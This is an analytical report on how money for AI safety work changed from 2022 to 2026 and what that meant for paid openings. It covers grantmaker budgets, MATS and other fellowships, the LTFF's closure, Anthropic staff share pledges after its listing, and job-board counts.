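McAleese selected grants for research on the risks of advanced AI from Open Philanthropy's database. Manifund's figure is the total of all public grants from two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Open Philanthropy's own figures for technical safety grants are easier to compare because they cover one programme in all four years.

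| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety grants, by its own count | About $25M | About $25M by October | $46M | $157M |
| AI safety grants, by outside counts | Over $70M | About $46M | $63.6M | $409M |

In the first row, the 2022 and 2023 figures come from Cotra's *New roles on my team*, and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The two $46 million figures match by coincidence. One covers all AI safety grants in 2023, and the other covers technical grants in 2024.

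Even Open Philanthropy's own figures for its technical grants in 2024 differ. Staff put the total at $40 million in a recruitment post, while the chief executive had earlier written of roughly $50 million. By any of these figures, technical grants grew three- to fourfold in 2025. The figures exclude grants for AI policy and for bringing people into the field, which may have grown at a different rate.

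Manifund's count of 232 grants probably omits some of Coefficient Giving's small technical grants because they never appeared in the public list. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical grants in 2025. If the count included them all, the remaining 30 or so grants would have averaged about $8 million each, which seems unlikely.

The table also shows that Open Philanthropy's technical grants held steady in 2023, while its total AI safety grants fell by about a third. The decline came from cuts to other work or from the timing of large grants.

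### Why the money came back

About half of the money for technical research in 2024 went to benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks for AI systems. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) put spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million. That left about $25 million for all other technical research, no more than in 2022 or 2023.

In hindsight, Berger thought this was too slow. He blamed difficulty in hiring senior grantmakers and disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved, and did not cite a lack of money. Open Philanthropy had searched for an experienced outsider to run the programme and failed to find one. Peter Favaloro took it over in late 2024, when Cotra moved to other work.

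By early 2025 Coefficient Giving had changed its mind about the value of technical AI safety research. AI models had become capable enough for researchers to test ideas about dangerous behaviour directly, and the funder now saw money and people as the main limits on progress. It also changed how it approved technical grants so that staff could move faster. The funding shock of 2025 therefore began with the funder's new view of the research, though rising stock markets may have made it easier to act on that view.

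Some of the money might have come at the expense of other causes. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) describes a steady fall in effective altruism grantmaking since 2022, with global health grants reduced to fund AI work. But its 2025 figures were rough estimates, and Coefficient Giving reported that its total giving rose by more than half that year, to over $1 billion, so it could have expanded its AI grants without cutting others.

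SFF recovered too. It recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, and 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. That is about $29 million, close to its total for 2023.

### The 2025 request for proposals

In 2023 Cotra had no time to open an application form for technical research. Her successors opened one in early 2025 and planned to spend about $40 million in five months, or substantially more if the proposals were good enough. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists 21 research areas. The staff marked eight as favourites, including ways to keep control of a model working against its developers. They set a high bar for three others, including theoretical work on what the risks are.

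Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those who passed this stage submitted a full proposal, and staff aimed to decide within about two months. Most grants were expected to be between $50,000 and $5 million. Eligible uses included computing costs, salaries for a project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory and a new organisation.

Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to learn how much demand there was, so they encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. The staff soon had more proposals than they could examine, so some applicants were competing for staff time as well as money. According to a November 2025 job advert, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, the team had only three grantmakers and had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals.

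The published totals cover all technical grants, so they don't show how many came from the request for proposals. Technical giving rose by $111 million in 2025. Grants from the request could have totalled much more than the planned $40 million, but some of the increase went to organisations the team already supported.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar round, the Alignment Project, which received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. At most 7.5% of all applications were successful. With £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, the grants could average up to £450,000. Both programmes mainly suited people who could already lead a research project. A beginner was more likely to benefit from being hired by one of them than from winning a grant.

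### How many beginners could the new grants employ?

At the illustrative cost of $200,000 a year per post, the extra $111 million would pay for about 555 years of work. Beginners would get about 33 of those years if they did 6% of the work, the early-career share of open roles in the June 2026 snapshot, and nearly 140 if they did a quarter. Both figures are upper limits for those shares because part of the money went to computing and other research costs.

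In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The whole sum appears in the 2025 total, although FAR.AI will be spending it into 2028. If it all went on staff, it could cover about 48 posts a year. The grant was partly for a larger research team and partly for a new internship and fellowship programme, so at least some of it was meant for newcomers.

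University grants can pay for beginners to work as research students. Huan Sun, a computer science professor, won two grants through the request for proposals, according to a university notice reposted by Granted AI. She could spend the money on a new student's salary, on computing, or on someone already in her group. The university announced the awards on 2 September, four and a half months after the main deadline. Any new student would probably have started even later, so openings lagged behind the rise in grants.

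### A call for more donors

While its own giving was growing this fast, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argued that the field needed other donors. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2 October 2025) claims that the organisation could usually point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants it was making with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

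This was partly because Good Ventures did not want to fund everything. For example, some conservative groups working on AI policy were a poor fit. Other organisations could lose influence by taking its money. A European policy group, for instance, might be more persuasive if its donors were European. Many of the strongest grantees also wanted no single donor to supply most of their budget.

This affected hiring, because an organisation that refuses to take more than half its income from Good Ventures can grow only as fast as its other donors allow. A new donor who gives it $1 may make room for another $1 from Good Ventures. Losing a donor who pays for five posts could likewise force it to cut ten.

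Open Philanthropy had an interest in arguing for more variety among donors, since it was recruiting donors to advise. It also defined AI safety funding broadly. It put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, at least four times McAleese's total of $111 million for the funders he counted. The case for more variety doesn't depend on that estimate, though, and the FTX collapse had already shown the risk of relying on too few donors.

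### Where the fellowship money came from

Training fellowships gave newcomers a more direct way to benefit from the grant money. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, described a severe shortage of skilled people and listed fellowships among the remedies that Open Philanthropy funded. It supported MATS, the Astra Fellowship, LASR Labs and ERA-AI, programmes that pair newcomers with research mentors.

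Much of this support came from a separate capacity-building team, so the tripling of technical grants is a poor guide to fellowship budgets. That team also funded ARENA, which trains people in machine learning engineering for AI safety jobs. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* records a grant to ARENA of £845,790 (about $1.04 million) in January 2025.

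Other training grants came from the main AI budget. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of public grants, includes $461,069 for Training for Good and its fellowship in European technology policy, $140,382 for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps and $100,000 for a bootcamp at the University of California, Berkeley. Bootcamps are short courses and count as entry-level openings only if they pay participants. All four grants totaled about $1.7 million, roughly 1% of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety that year.

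### MATS reaches about 100 places

The MATS fellowship grew out of a student side project that received $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. The first cohort under the MATS name had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2025 the programme ran twice a year, with about 100 people in each cohort.

| MATS cohort | Places | Length | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort | 5 | Not stated | Not stated |
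| Two cohorts before April 2025 | 80–90 each | 10 weeks | Not stated |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 10 weeks | Not stated |
| Recruited in September 2025 | About 100 | 12 weeks | $14,400 |

The second row comes from a notice by MATS (2025), which doesn't make clear whether 80 to 90 is the size of each cohort or the total for both. It is probably the size of each, because Berger wrote in the same month that MATS was training more than 100 people a year. If so, the winter cohort and the 98 people listed in MATS's *Summer 2025* add up to about 180 participants in 2025.

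MATS accepts between 4% and 7% of all applicants, according to Coefficient Giving. This rate can fall even as places are added if applications grow faster. For example, an 85-place cohort with a 7% acceptance rate would have about 1,200 applicants. With 98 places, the rate would rise to 8% if applications stayed the same, but fall to 4% if they doubled to about 2,450. In the second case, about 1,240 more people would be turned away than from the 85-place cohort. These calculations are illustrative and don't show how the rate changed between cohorts.

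However, the standard for getting in rose, and a newcomer might now need one training programme to qualify for another. When a newcomer asked about the summer 2025 programme, MATS replied that its bar "has raised significantly over the last few years" and suggested taking a course such as ARENA or ML4Good first.

MATS calls AI safety "talent-constrained" despite receiving so many applications. Both can be true if few applicants meet its standard, or if it is hard to tell from an application who would do well. Mentors seem to have been less scarce. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and the programme had 57 mentors, one for every 1.7 fellows. The selectors may have found many of the others unsuitable, but it is evidently easier to find people willing to supervise for ten weeks than people to manage permanent staff.

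The pay was modest by the standards of AI companies. MATS offered $14,400 for 12 weeks, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of an advert. That is $1,200 a week, compared with $3,850 in Anthropic's fellowship. MATS also provided housing, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing. The stipend and computing budget came to $26,400, slightly more than the LTFF's median AI safety grant. Before housing and staff, a three-month mentored place therefore cost a donor about as much as a small grant that might have supported six months of independent work.

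MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Its call for applications to that year's autumn cohort offered $5,000 a month and closed on 7 June.

### What a ten-week place adds

The 98 fellowship places in summer 2025 provided only about 19 person-years of work, and about 180 places across the year provided 35. FAR.AI's grant alone could pay for 48 person-years annually, though experienced staff would do much of that work.

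MATS lets selected fellows continue for another six to 12 months. If half of the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 cohort did so, they would add a combined 25 to 49 years of work, more than the whole cohort did in the original ten weeks. These extensions would not create paid openings for more newcomers, but they would give the fellows who stayed more time to finish a paper and look for a job.

Most fellows seem to find a job. Coefficient Giving cites a MATS figure that more than 80% of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, while MATS's current figure is 75% of those who took part before 2026. Both rely on the programme's own tracking, and Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife works at MATS. The figures could also include people on another temporary fellowship. MATS rejects at least 93% of applicants, so it picks many people who would have found work without it.

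If 75% of about 180 fellows a year stayed in AI safety, they would need around 135 positions. On the day of the June 2026 snapshot, eight organisations had only about four early-career roles open between them. Many alumni must have found positions elsewhere, moved into jobs meant for more experienced people, or taken posts that nobody advertised. The fellowship therefore probably qualified them for jobs they could not have got before, rather than just delaying their search.

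MATS does not create most of the jobs its alumni take. When an alumnus fills an existing vacancy, another applicant misses out. The fellowship places were new openings, but the later jobs depended on employers having money and supervisors. For the quarter of alumni not working in AI safety, the fellowship may have been their only paid opening in the field.

### Fewer small grants from the LTFF

Many people who wanted a small grant to work alone did not benefit from the recovery. The LTFF had been making 100 to 200 grants a year, worth about $5.4 million in 2024, but Manifund estimates that the LTFF gave only $1.2 million in 2025, in 20 grants. Manifund's figures are often best guesses, but even if the true total were $3 million, it would be little more than half of the 2024 total.

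Manifund may have offset part of the LTFF's decline. McAleese estimates that it gave $1.5 million in 2024, and Manifund reports giving $6 million in 144 grants in 2025. This $4.5 million increase is slightly more than the LTFF's $4.2 million decline, and the average grant of about $42,000 was close to the LTFF's. However, some of Manifund's money came from other funders, and not all of it went to individuals. Applicants also had to propose their projects in public, which may have deterred people who did not want their employers to know they hoped to leave.

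Growth at MATS could not have made up for the missing LTFF grants. Its summer 2025 cohort had about 8 to 18 more places than each of the previous two, while the LTFF made at least 80 fewer grants in 2025 than in a normal year. Some of those grants would have gone to other causes or to established researchers, but the gap is still large. Company fellowships, which began to expand that year, may have taken some of the same people.

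Open Philanthropy's request for proposals was a poor substitute for a small grant. Most of its awards were at least $50,000, twice the LTFF's median for AI safety, and applicants needed a research plan that would convince a technical grantmaker. Conceptual work was one of the three areas with a high bar, which made it harder still for newcomers drawn to theory. Open Philanthropy still offered separate career grants, but 2025 may have been a harder year than 2023 for someone who wanted a few months to explore an unusual idea without a mentor.

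## Money from AI company shares in 2026

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange the next day. The company's founders and many of its staff had promised much of their stock to charity, so AI safety organisations could expect more money than the field had ever had. Little of it was available for salaries that year because most holders were in a lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders cannot sell their shares and sometimes cannot give them away.

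### From a share to a salary

When Anthropic employees give shares to charity, the company adds more. For staff whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later, it adds one share for each share they give, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. For longer-serving staff, it adds three, according to *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026).

Suppose an employee who joined in 2022 pledges 10,000 shares. At the listing price, the money would reach a new researcher like this:

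1. The employee promises shares worth $830,000. The promise alone pays for nothing.
2. The employee donates the shares after they vest, which means the employee owns them outright. Anthropic adds 30,000 non-voting shares, so the gift grows to 40,000 shares, or $3.32 million.
3. The shares go into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money or shares irrevocably given to charity until the donor recommends a recipient. These accounts have no minimum yearly payout, so the shares can stay there for years.
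4. Someone has to buy the shares. While a company is private, holders usually wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale to investors. After a listing they can sell on the stock exchange, but only once any lock-up ends.
5. The donor picks an organisation, often with help from an adviser such as Longview Philanthropy or a grantmaker such as Coefficient Giving.
6. The organisation sets a budget, finds a supervisor and advertises a post. At the illustrative cost of $200,000 a year, $3.32 million would pay for four posts for about four years.

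An employee hired in 2025 who gave the same 10,000 shares would produce $1.66 million, enough for two of those posts. For both employees, donating shares raises more for charity than selling them and donating the cash, because the match applies only to donated shares. The extra shares should also be easy to sell, because under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing with the US financial regulator, non-voting shares generally turn into ordinary ones when sold to an unconnected buyer.

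The lock-up for most holders lasts up to 180 days and would end on 17 May 2027 if it runs from the date of the prospectus. If a grantmaker then took two months and recruitment another three, the first posts would start around October 2027. The lock-up may end earlier, after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. Donors with cash from earlier share sales don't have to wait.

### Few employees wanted to sell early

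Staff had some chances to sell before the listing. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares from people who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each could sell up to a fifth of their shares, for no more than $2 million.

In February 2026, Anthropic opened a much larger tender offer, for up to $6 billion of shares. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) had reported the plan on 4 February. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the offer as the first time staff could sell, but there had been a buyback in 2025. Investors reportedly struggled to find enough employees willing to sell.

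Protos reports that the tender offer took place in April at $25.91 a share, adjusted for a later share split. That price matches Anthropic's February funding round, so this is probably the same sale, opened in February and completed in April. The sellers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and her husband Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

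Staff who kept their shares did well, because the $6 billion of shares that investors had hoped to buy would have been worth about $19 billion at the listing price. An employee who planned to give everything away could pay for three times as many jobs by waiting until November. But because of the wait, newcomers looking for a job in 2026 got nothing from those shares.

### What the founders and staff have promised

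Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. An Associated Press story carried by KSL values this pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, and two share counts support that figure. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts the founders' combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares, and 80% of those would be worth $112 billion at $83 a share. The seven holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to 1.70 billion shares, including some stock options, and 80% of those would be worth $113 billion at the same price.

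The pledge's estimated value rose from about $38 billion early in 2026 to $79 billion in October and $112 billion in November, although the founders did not promise a larger share of their wealth. The filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes, and the founders have not settled who will receive the money or when. Their lock-up lasts up to a year, though they may be able to sell some shares after about six months.

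The employees' pledges are smaller, but the money could move sooner. About half of the staff take part in the donation programme. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that they have pledged $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion. TechCrunch assumed a price of about $95 a share; at $83, the amounts would be $20 billion and $46 billion. The ratio of matching money to pledges implies that people who qualify for the 3-to-1 match made about two-thirds of the pledges by value.

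Anthropic expects about 20% of its shares to go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The founders' pledge accounts for roughly 8% and a new company fund for 5%, leaving up to 7% for the staff programme. TechCrunch's estimate for that programme is just under 5%, which is consistent with Anthropic's total if the company rounded up from 18%. If the total really is 20%, staff have pledged more than TechCrunch estimated.

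Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on 18 October. The company wholly owns the fund and has put in 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half from a set baseline. If the listing price is that baseline, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic has not said when the fund will start giving money away.

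Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, rather than to AI safety. This money is separate from the new fund. Both The Straits Times and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’* describe it as an earlier commitment.

### What has moved, and how much AI safety might get

A note in Anthropic's accounts is the best evidence that shares have already changed hands. In August 2026 employees donated shares that the company then had to match, at a cost of $2 billion. Protos reports that the company handed over about 28 million shares in October to meet this obligation. Employees had given about 9 million shares if every donor qualified for the 3-to-1 match, or 28 million if they all qualified for 1-to-1. Including the match, charities or donor-advised funds therefore received between 37 million and 56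 million shares, worth $3.1 billion to $4.6 billion at the listing price.

| Money, for all causes | Value at $83 a share | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112B | Founders may withdraw it; lock-up of up to a year |
| Employees' pledges | About $20B | Many staff cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Match on those pledges | About $46B | Anthropic adds shares when staff donate theirs |
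| Public Benefit Fund | About $70B | Anthropic owns the fund and has set no dates for grants |
| August donations with their match | $3.1B–$4.6B | Donors and Anthropic have handed over the shares |

TechCrunch's estimate of pledges may include the August donations, so adding the rows could count those donations twice. Even the donations are not yet spending on AI safety, since the shares may still be in donor-advised funds and some donors will choose other causes.

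There is little evidence of how much AI safety will receive. Dario Amodei presented the founders' pledge mainly as a response to inequality, arguing that people made rich by AI have a duty to address its economic effects. The US treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to a government savings programme for children. The Associated Press story describes charities working on global poverty and animal welfare that also hope for some of the money. Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending by the company and is little guide to how its staff will donate.

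The fraction of this money that goes to AI safety matters more than the exact stock price. If AI safety got 1% of the $66 billion in employee pledges and matching shares, spread over ten years, it would receive $66 million a year, about twice what the FTX Future Fund gave it in 2022. At 10%, it would receive $660 million a year, well above Coefficient Giving's $409 million in 2025. At $200,000 per post, those sums would pay for about 330 or 3,300 posts a year, but only some of them would be open to beginners.

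Donors may also take longer to give than expected. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had managed to give away most of their fortunes. He thought donors from AI companies might give faster because they see the technology as both dangerous and promising. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a provider of donor-advised funds that works with Anthropic, said people in AI were already giving. However, his company gains when they open accounts, and money in an account has not yet reached a charity.

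### The large funders' plans

Grantmakers were already preparing to give much more in 2026. The plans below are one compiler's estimates from public information, not published budgets.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Link to AI company shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 70 | Possible, but of unknown size |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $60M | $350M | 13 | Depends on its donors |
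| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | 2 | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |

If the estimates are right, these three funders would give $1.6 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times their total for 2025. Only the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, about 16% of the total, has a clear link to AI company shares. The foundation planned to give $1 billion across all its causes during the year, so it would reach $250 million for AI safety only if the field got about a quarter of that money.

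Longview's figure is less certain than it looks. The total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the compiler doubled that increase to estimate the whole year. If much of the increase came from a few large gifts in the spring, the estimate would be too high. Some of Longview's clients may work at AI companies, but the estimate doesn't separate their money from other clients' money.

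Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it, according to the Associated Press. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, so it is hard to tell how much of the $1 billion depends on Anthropic's success. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has said it might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster.

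Newcomers are more likely to benefit from this money when an organisation the OpenAI Foundation supports hires them or offers them a fellowship than through a direct grant. The foundation has two people working on its AI grants, and each would have to give away $125 million, about four times what Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to distribute. They cannot assess thousands of requests for a few months' pay, and the foundation has no open application form.

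### The LTFF closes, and smaller funders take over

The LTFF closed just as this money was about to arrive. Its managers announced in August 2026 that they would step back, and they chose not to pass on the fund's name because its record reflected their own judgement. One outgoing manager acknowledged that many people wanted more grantmakers to handle donations from AI company staff, but did not think a lack of time to evaluate applications was the main limit on good giving. The manager thought the field had a greater need for people who notice important ideas that others have missed, and that other work developed that skill better than full-time grantmaking.

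The LTFF does not seem to have closed for lack of money. Its managers planned to allocate up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and to use the rest to start the Transformative AI Fund under Lowe Lundin. When the LTFF opened in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several funders had programmes for career changes, technical research and policy, so applicants lost less from the closure than they would have in 2023.

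| Route for small grants | Who can use it | When it decides | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Individuals and early-stage projects | On a rolling basis | At least a quarter of the LTFF's remaining balance, plus donations |
| Lightcone Commons | Individuals, charities and companies, in any country | About every three months | $15M–$25M expected in the first round, as of August 2026 |
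| BlueDot's career transition grants | People moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity | In about two weeks | 84 grants worth $5.3M by late 2026 |

For a beginner without contacts, the Transformative AI Fund is the closest equivalent to the old LTFF. It makes small grants, and people can apply at any time without an introduction. But it has a short track record, and its later budget depends on new donors. Its scope is also narrower than the LTFF's official one, which covered the long-term future in general, though the LTFF mostly funded work on AI risk in its last years.

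Lightcone Commons uses the method that SFF developed for its own rounds. Evaluators rank the projects, each funder chooses which evaluators to trust and how much, and funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to what they are giving overall. A newcomer therefore needs only one evaluator who rates the project highly and one funder who relies on that evaluator. With applicants' consent, the LTFF sent most of its pending applications to the first round, so those applicants did not have to start again. That round took applications until 23 August, and its recommendations were due two months later, much sooner than SFF's main round. A newcomer still has to compete with teams asking for far larger sums.

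BlueDot's career grants already total about as much as the LTFF gave in all of 2024. They support fewer people per dollar because the average grant is larger. They also require a full-time commitment, which suits an engineer leaving a job better than a student who wants to try research over a summer.

None of this funding clearly depends on Anthropic's staff yet. The named backers of Lightcone Commons include Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, who supported AI safety long before the listing. Other backers are anonymous, and a few of them could be AI company employees. Coefficient Giving helps fund BlueDot's grants.

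### Hiring before the money arrives

Expected donations can lead to job openings before the money arrives if existing donors give more now. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who leads a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued that donors should do this. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from others that year and $10 million the next. An extra $100,000 would make up about 9% of the charity's budget in the first year but only 1% in the second. Given in the first year, it could also pay for managers and systems that would help the charity use the $10 million well.

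Some funders and charities have acted on this reasoning outside AI safety. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been stockpiling mobile phones to reach more people.

The AI safety employers Redwood Research and Epoch AI also grew during 2026 with support from Coefficient Giving, before most Anthropic staff could sell or donate their listed shares. If the expected windfall encouraged Coefficient Giving to spend faster, some of the new jobs may be an early result. But Coefficient Giving had already begun increasing its technical grants in 2025 because it had changed its view of the research, so the jobs might have opened anyway.

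Anthropic has also paid directly for early-career jobs outside AI safety. In June 2026 it committed $150 million to Claude Corps, more than ten times what BlueDot has given in grants. The program places early-career workers in nonprofits to help those organizations use AI, rather than to research its risks.

An organisation that hires because it expects a gift takes a risk similar to the one the Future Fund's grantees faced. If the money is late or the donor changes their mind, the newest employees may be the first to lose their jobs. Training people is a safer way to prepare because a fellowship has a fixed cost and an end date. A reader of Kaufman's post suggested funding training in interpretability research, so that enough people would be ready if Anthropic's staff later paid for jobs in the field.

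### Can the people who check Anthropic take its staff's money?

Some AI safety nonprofits test models from the companies whose employees may soon want to donate to them. METR, one of the best-known testing groups, does not accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. This rule does not automatically exclude an ordinary engineer at Anthropic, but METR told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

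Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published no policies on donations from these companies' employees when Transformer wrote about them in March 2026. A donation may pass through an account and a grantmaker before it reaches a nonprofit, so a nonprofit that wants to refuse such donations has to know where its grantmakers get their money.

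Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. If those nonprofits accept the donations, Anthropic may have fewer reviewers to choose from. A nonprofit waiting to sell donated shares would also gain if Anthropic's stock rose, which gives it a reason to avoid publishing bad news about the company.

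An evaluator that refuses the money may still be able to hire. If Anthropic's staff fund interpretability research, donors with no ties to AI companies can move their own money to METR. This depends on those donors noticing the funding gap and agreeing to fill it. Otherwise, junior jobs will grow fastest in research that AI companies welcome, while the groups that check those companies stay small.

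One commenter cited by Transformer predicted that donors from the AI industry would avoid funding its opponents. Transformer says that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI, and MIRI are unlikely to get much. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation comes from an organisation that did not get a grant, and funders may simply disagree with its strategy. Whatever the reason, people who want to work on a pause would benefit less from the new money.

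Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford University, sees a risk in companies paying people to hold them to account and would like rules that bind the whole industry. But he expects Anthropic's employees to keep most of their promises. He would welcome them spending money on AI safety because they know more about it than about most other causes. Their technical knowledge could help them find good projects that existing grantmakers have missed.

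More donors would not necessarily make funding decisions more varied. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the donation programme, so more than 2,600 people could make their own choices. If most of them ask Coefficient Giving for advice, it will have even more influence over which researchers get hired. Berger has said he does not expect Coefficient Giving to dominate the new donations, and it has long asked for other donors to balance its judgement. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, points out that Anthropic's staff can provide that balance only if they don't leave the decisions to Coefficient Giving.

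Anthropic's founders can give money away without losing control of the company. Sataua reports that together they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that each can keep a say in how the group votes after giving away 98% of their shares. Employees who donate may gain influence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as giving staff votes on certain special matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An evaluator funded by these donors would therefore be judging a company that its funders still help to run.

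Relying on one company's shares also makes funding less stable. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 on its third. That fall took about $12 billion off TechCrunch's estimate, based on a price of $95, of the Public Benefit Fund, staff pledges and match. A long decline would shrink donations that organisations had planned around.

The comparison with FTX is only partly fair. Anthropic sells a real product, and Kaufman pointed out that a bankruptcy court would not claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately. A nonprofit that had sold its shares could keep paying its staff even if Anthropic later failed. Waiting for the cash before hiring would avoid much of the remaining risk but delay new posts.

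## How many openings there were, year by year

Nobody has kept a full count of paid openings in AI safety. The longest public series comes from the 80,000 Hours job board, which listed an average of 63 new AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, a rise of 67%. Postings climbed throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025.

No monthly figures after 2024 appear to be public, but subtraction gives a rough average. The board carried 3,654 AI safety and security postings between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. At 63 a month, about 605 of them would have appeared in 2023, and at 105 a month, another 1,260 in 2024. That leaves about 1,790 for the 14.3 months from January 2025, or about 125 a month.

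This estimate is probably a little high. Postings rose during 2023, so the months before mid-March had fewer than average, and more than 605 of that year's 756 roles fell inside the period. If all 756 fell inside it, the later average would be 115 a month.

The monthly averages and the three-year total may also count different roles, since one covers "AI-related" jobs and the other covers jobs in AI safety and security. The later figure rises to about 137 a month if the averages include 10% more roles than the total would for the same months, and falls to about 111 if they include 10% fewer.

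Adverts from early 2026 give a similar result. *Jobs* (2026), an online list that uses the same experience tags as the 80,000 Hours board, shows about 60 AI roles posted from 20 February to 6 March. That was 11 working days, so the monthly rate was about 115. Another person's count might differ by a few, because the list mixes AI with other causes and some roles are borderline.

| Period | AI roles a month | Where the figure comes from |
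|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 63 | Published average |
| 2024 | 105 | Published average |
| January 2025 to early March 2026 | 115–125 | Three-year total minus 2023 and 2024 |
| 20 February to 6 March 2026 | About 115 | Count of listed adverts |

Advertised jobs therefore grew by only 10% to 20% after 2024, even though Open Philanthropy's technical grants more than tripled in 2025. Many of those grants came late in the year, and the jobs they paid for may not have been advertised by March 2026.

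### What a job board misses

The number of adverts differs from the number of openings because some adverts are repeats and some cover several hires. The 3,654 postings also include some expressions of interest, which may not have a vacancy yet, and perhaps a few volunteer positions. These errors could cancel out over three years, but they matter more in a count as small as 60.

Fellowships cause a much larger error. A single advert for MATS covers about 100 places. By one estimate, research fellowships across the field may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, compared with roughly 1,400 roles a year on the board, though some programmes are part-time or unpaid. Grants to individuals also go mostly uncounted. The board may list a funder's call for applications, but the 100 to 200 grants a year that the LTFF used to make never appeared as separate jobs, so the board's total could keep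 rising when the LTFF cut back in 2023.

Employers also fill many jobs without advertising them. The board's manager, Conor Barnes, estimated in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies* that more than 80% of senior hires in the effective altruism movement happen without a public posting, compared with about 20% of junior hires. If he is right, ten junior adverts represent 12 or 13 openings, while ten senior adverts represent at least 50, so job boards would make the field look more open to beginners than it is. His figures are impressions and cover more than AI safety.

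Few of the adverts lead to a traceable hire. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) describes a survey of 91 organisations, across all causes, that found about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates came from the board. The rest came through routes such as referrals and the employers' own websites.

Some of the growth comes from better searching. 80,000 Hours says its staff have become better at finding openings over the years. By March 2026 its AI postings had come from 540 organisations, many of them obscure.

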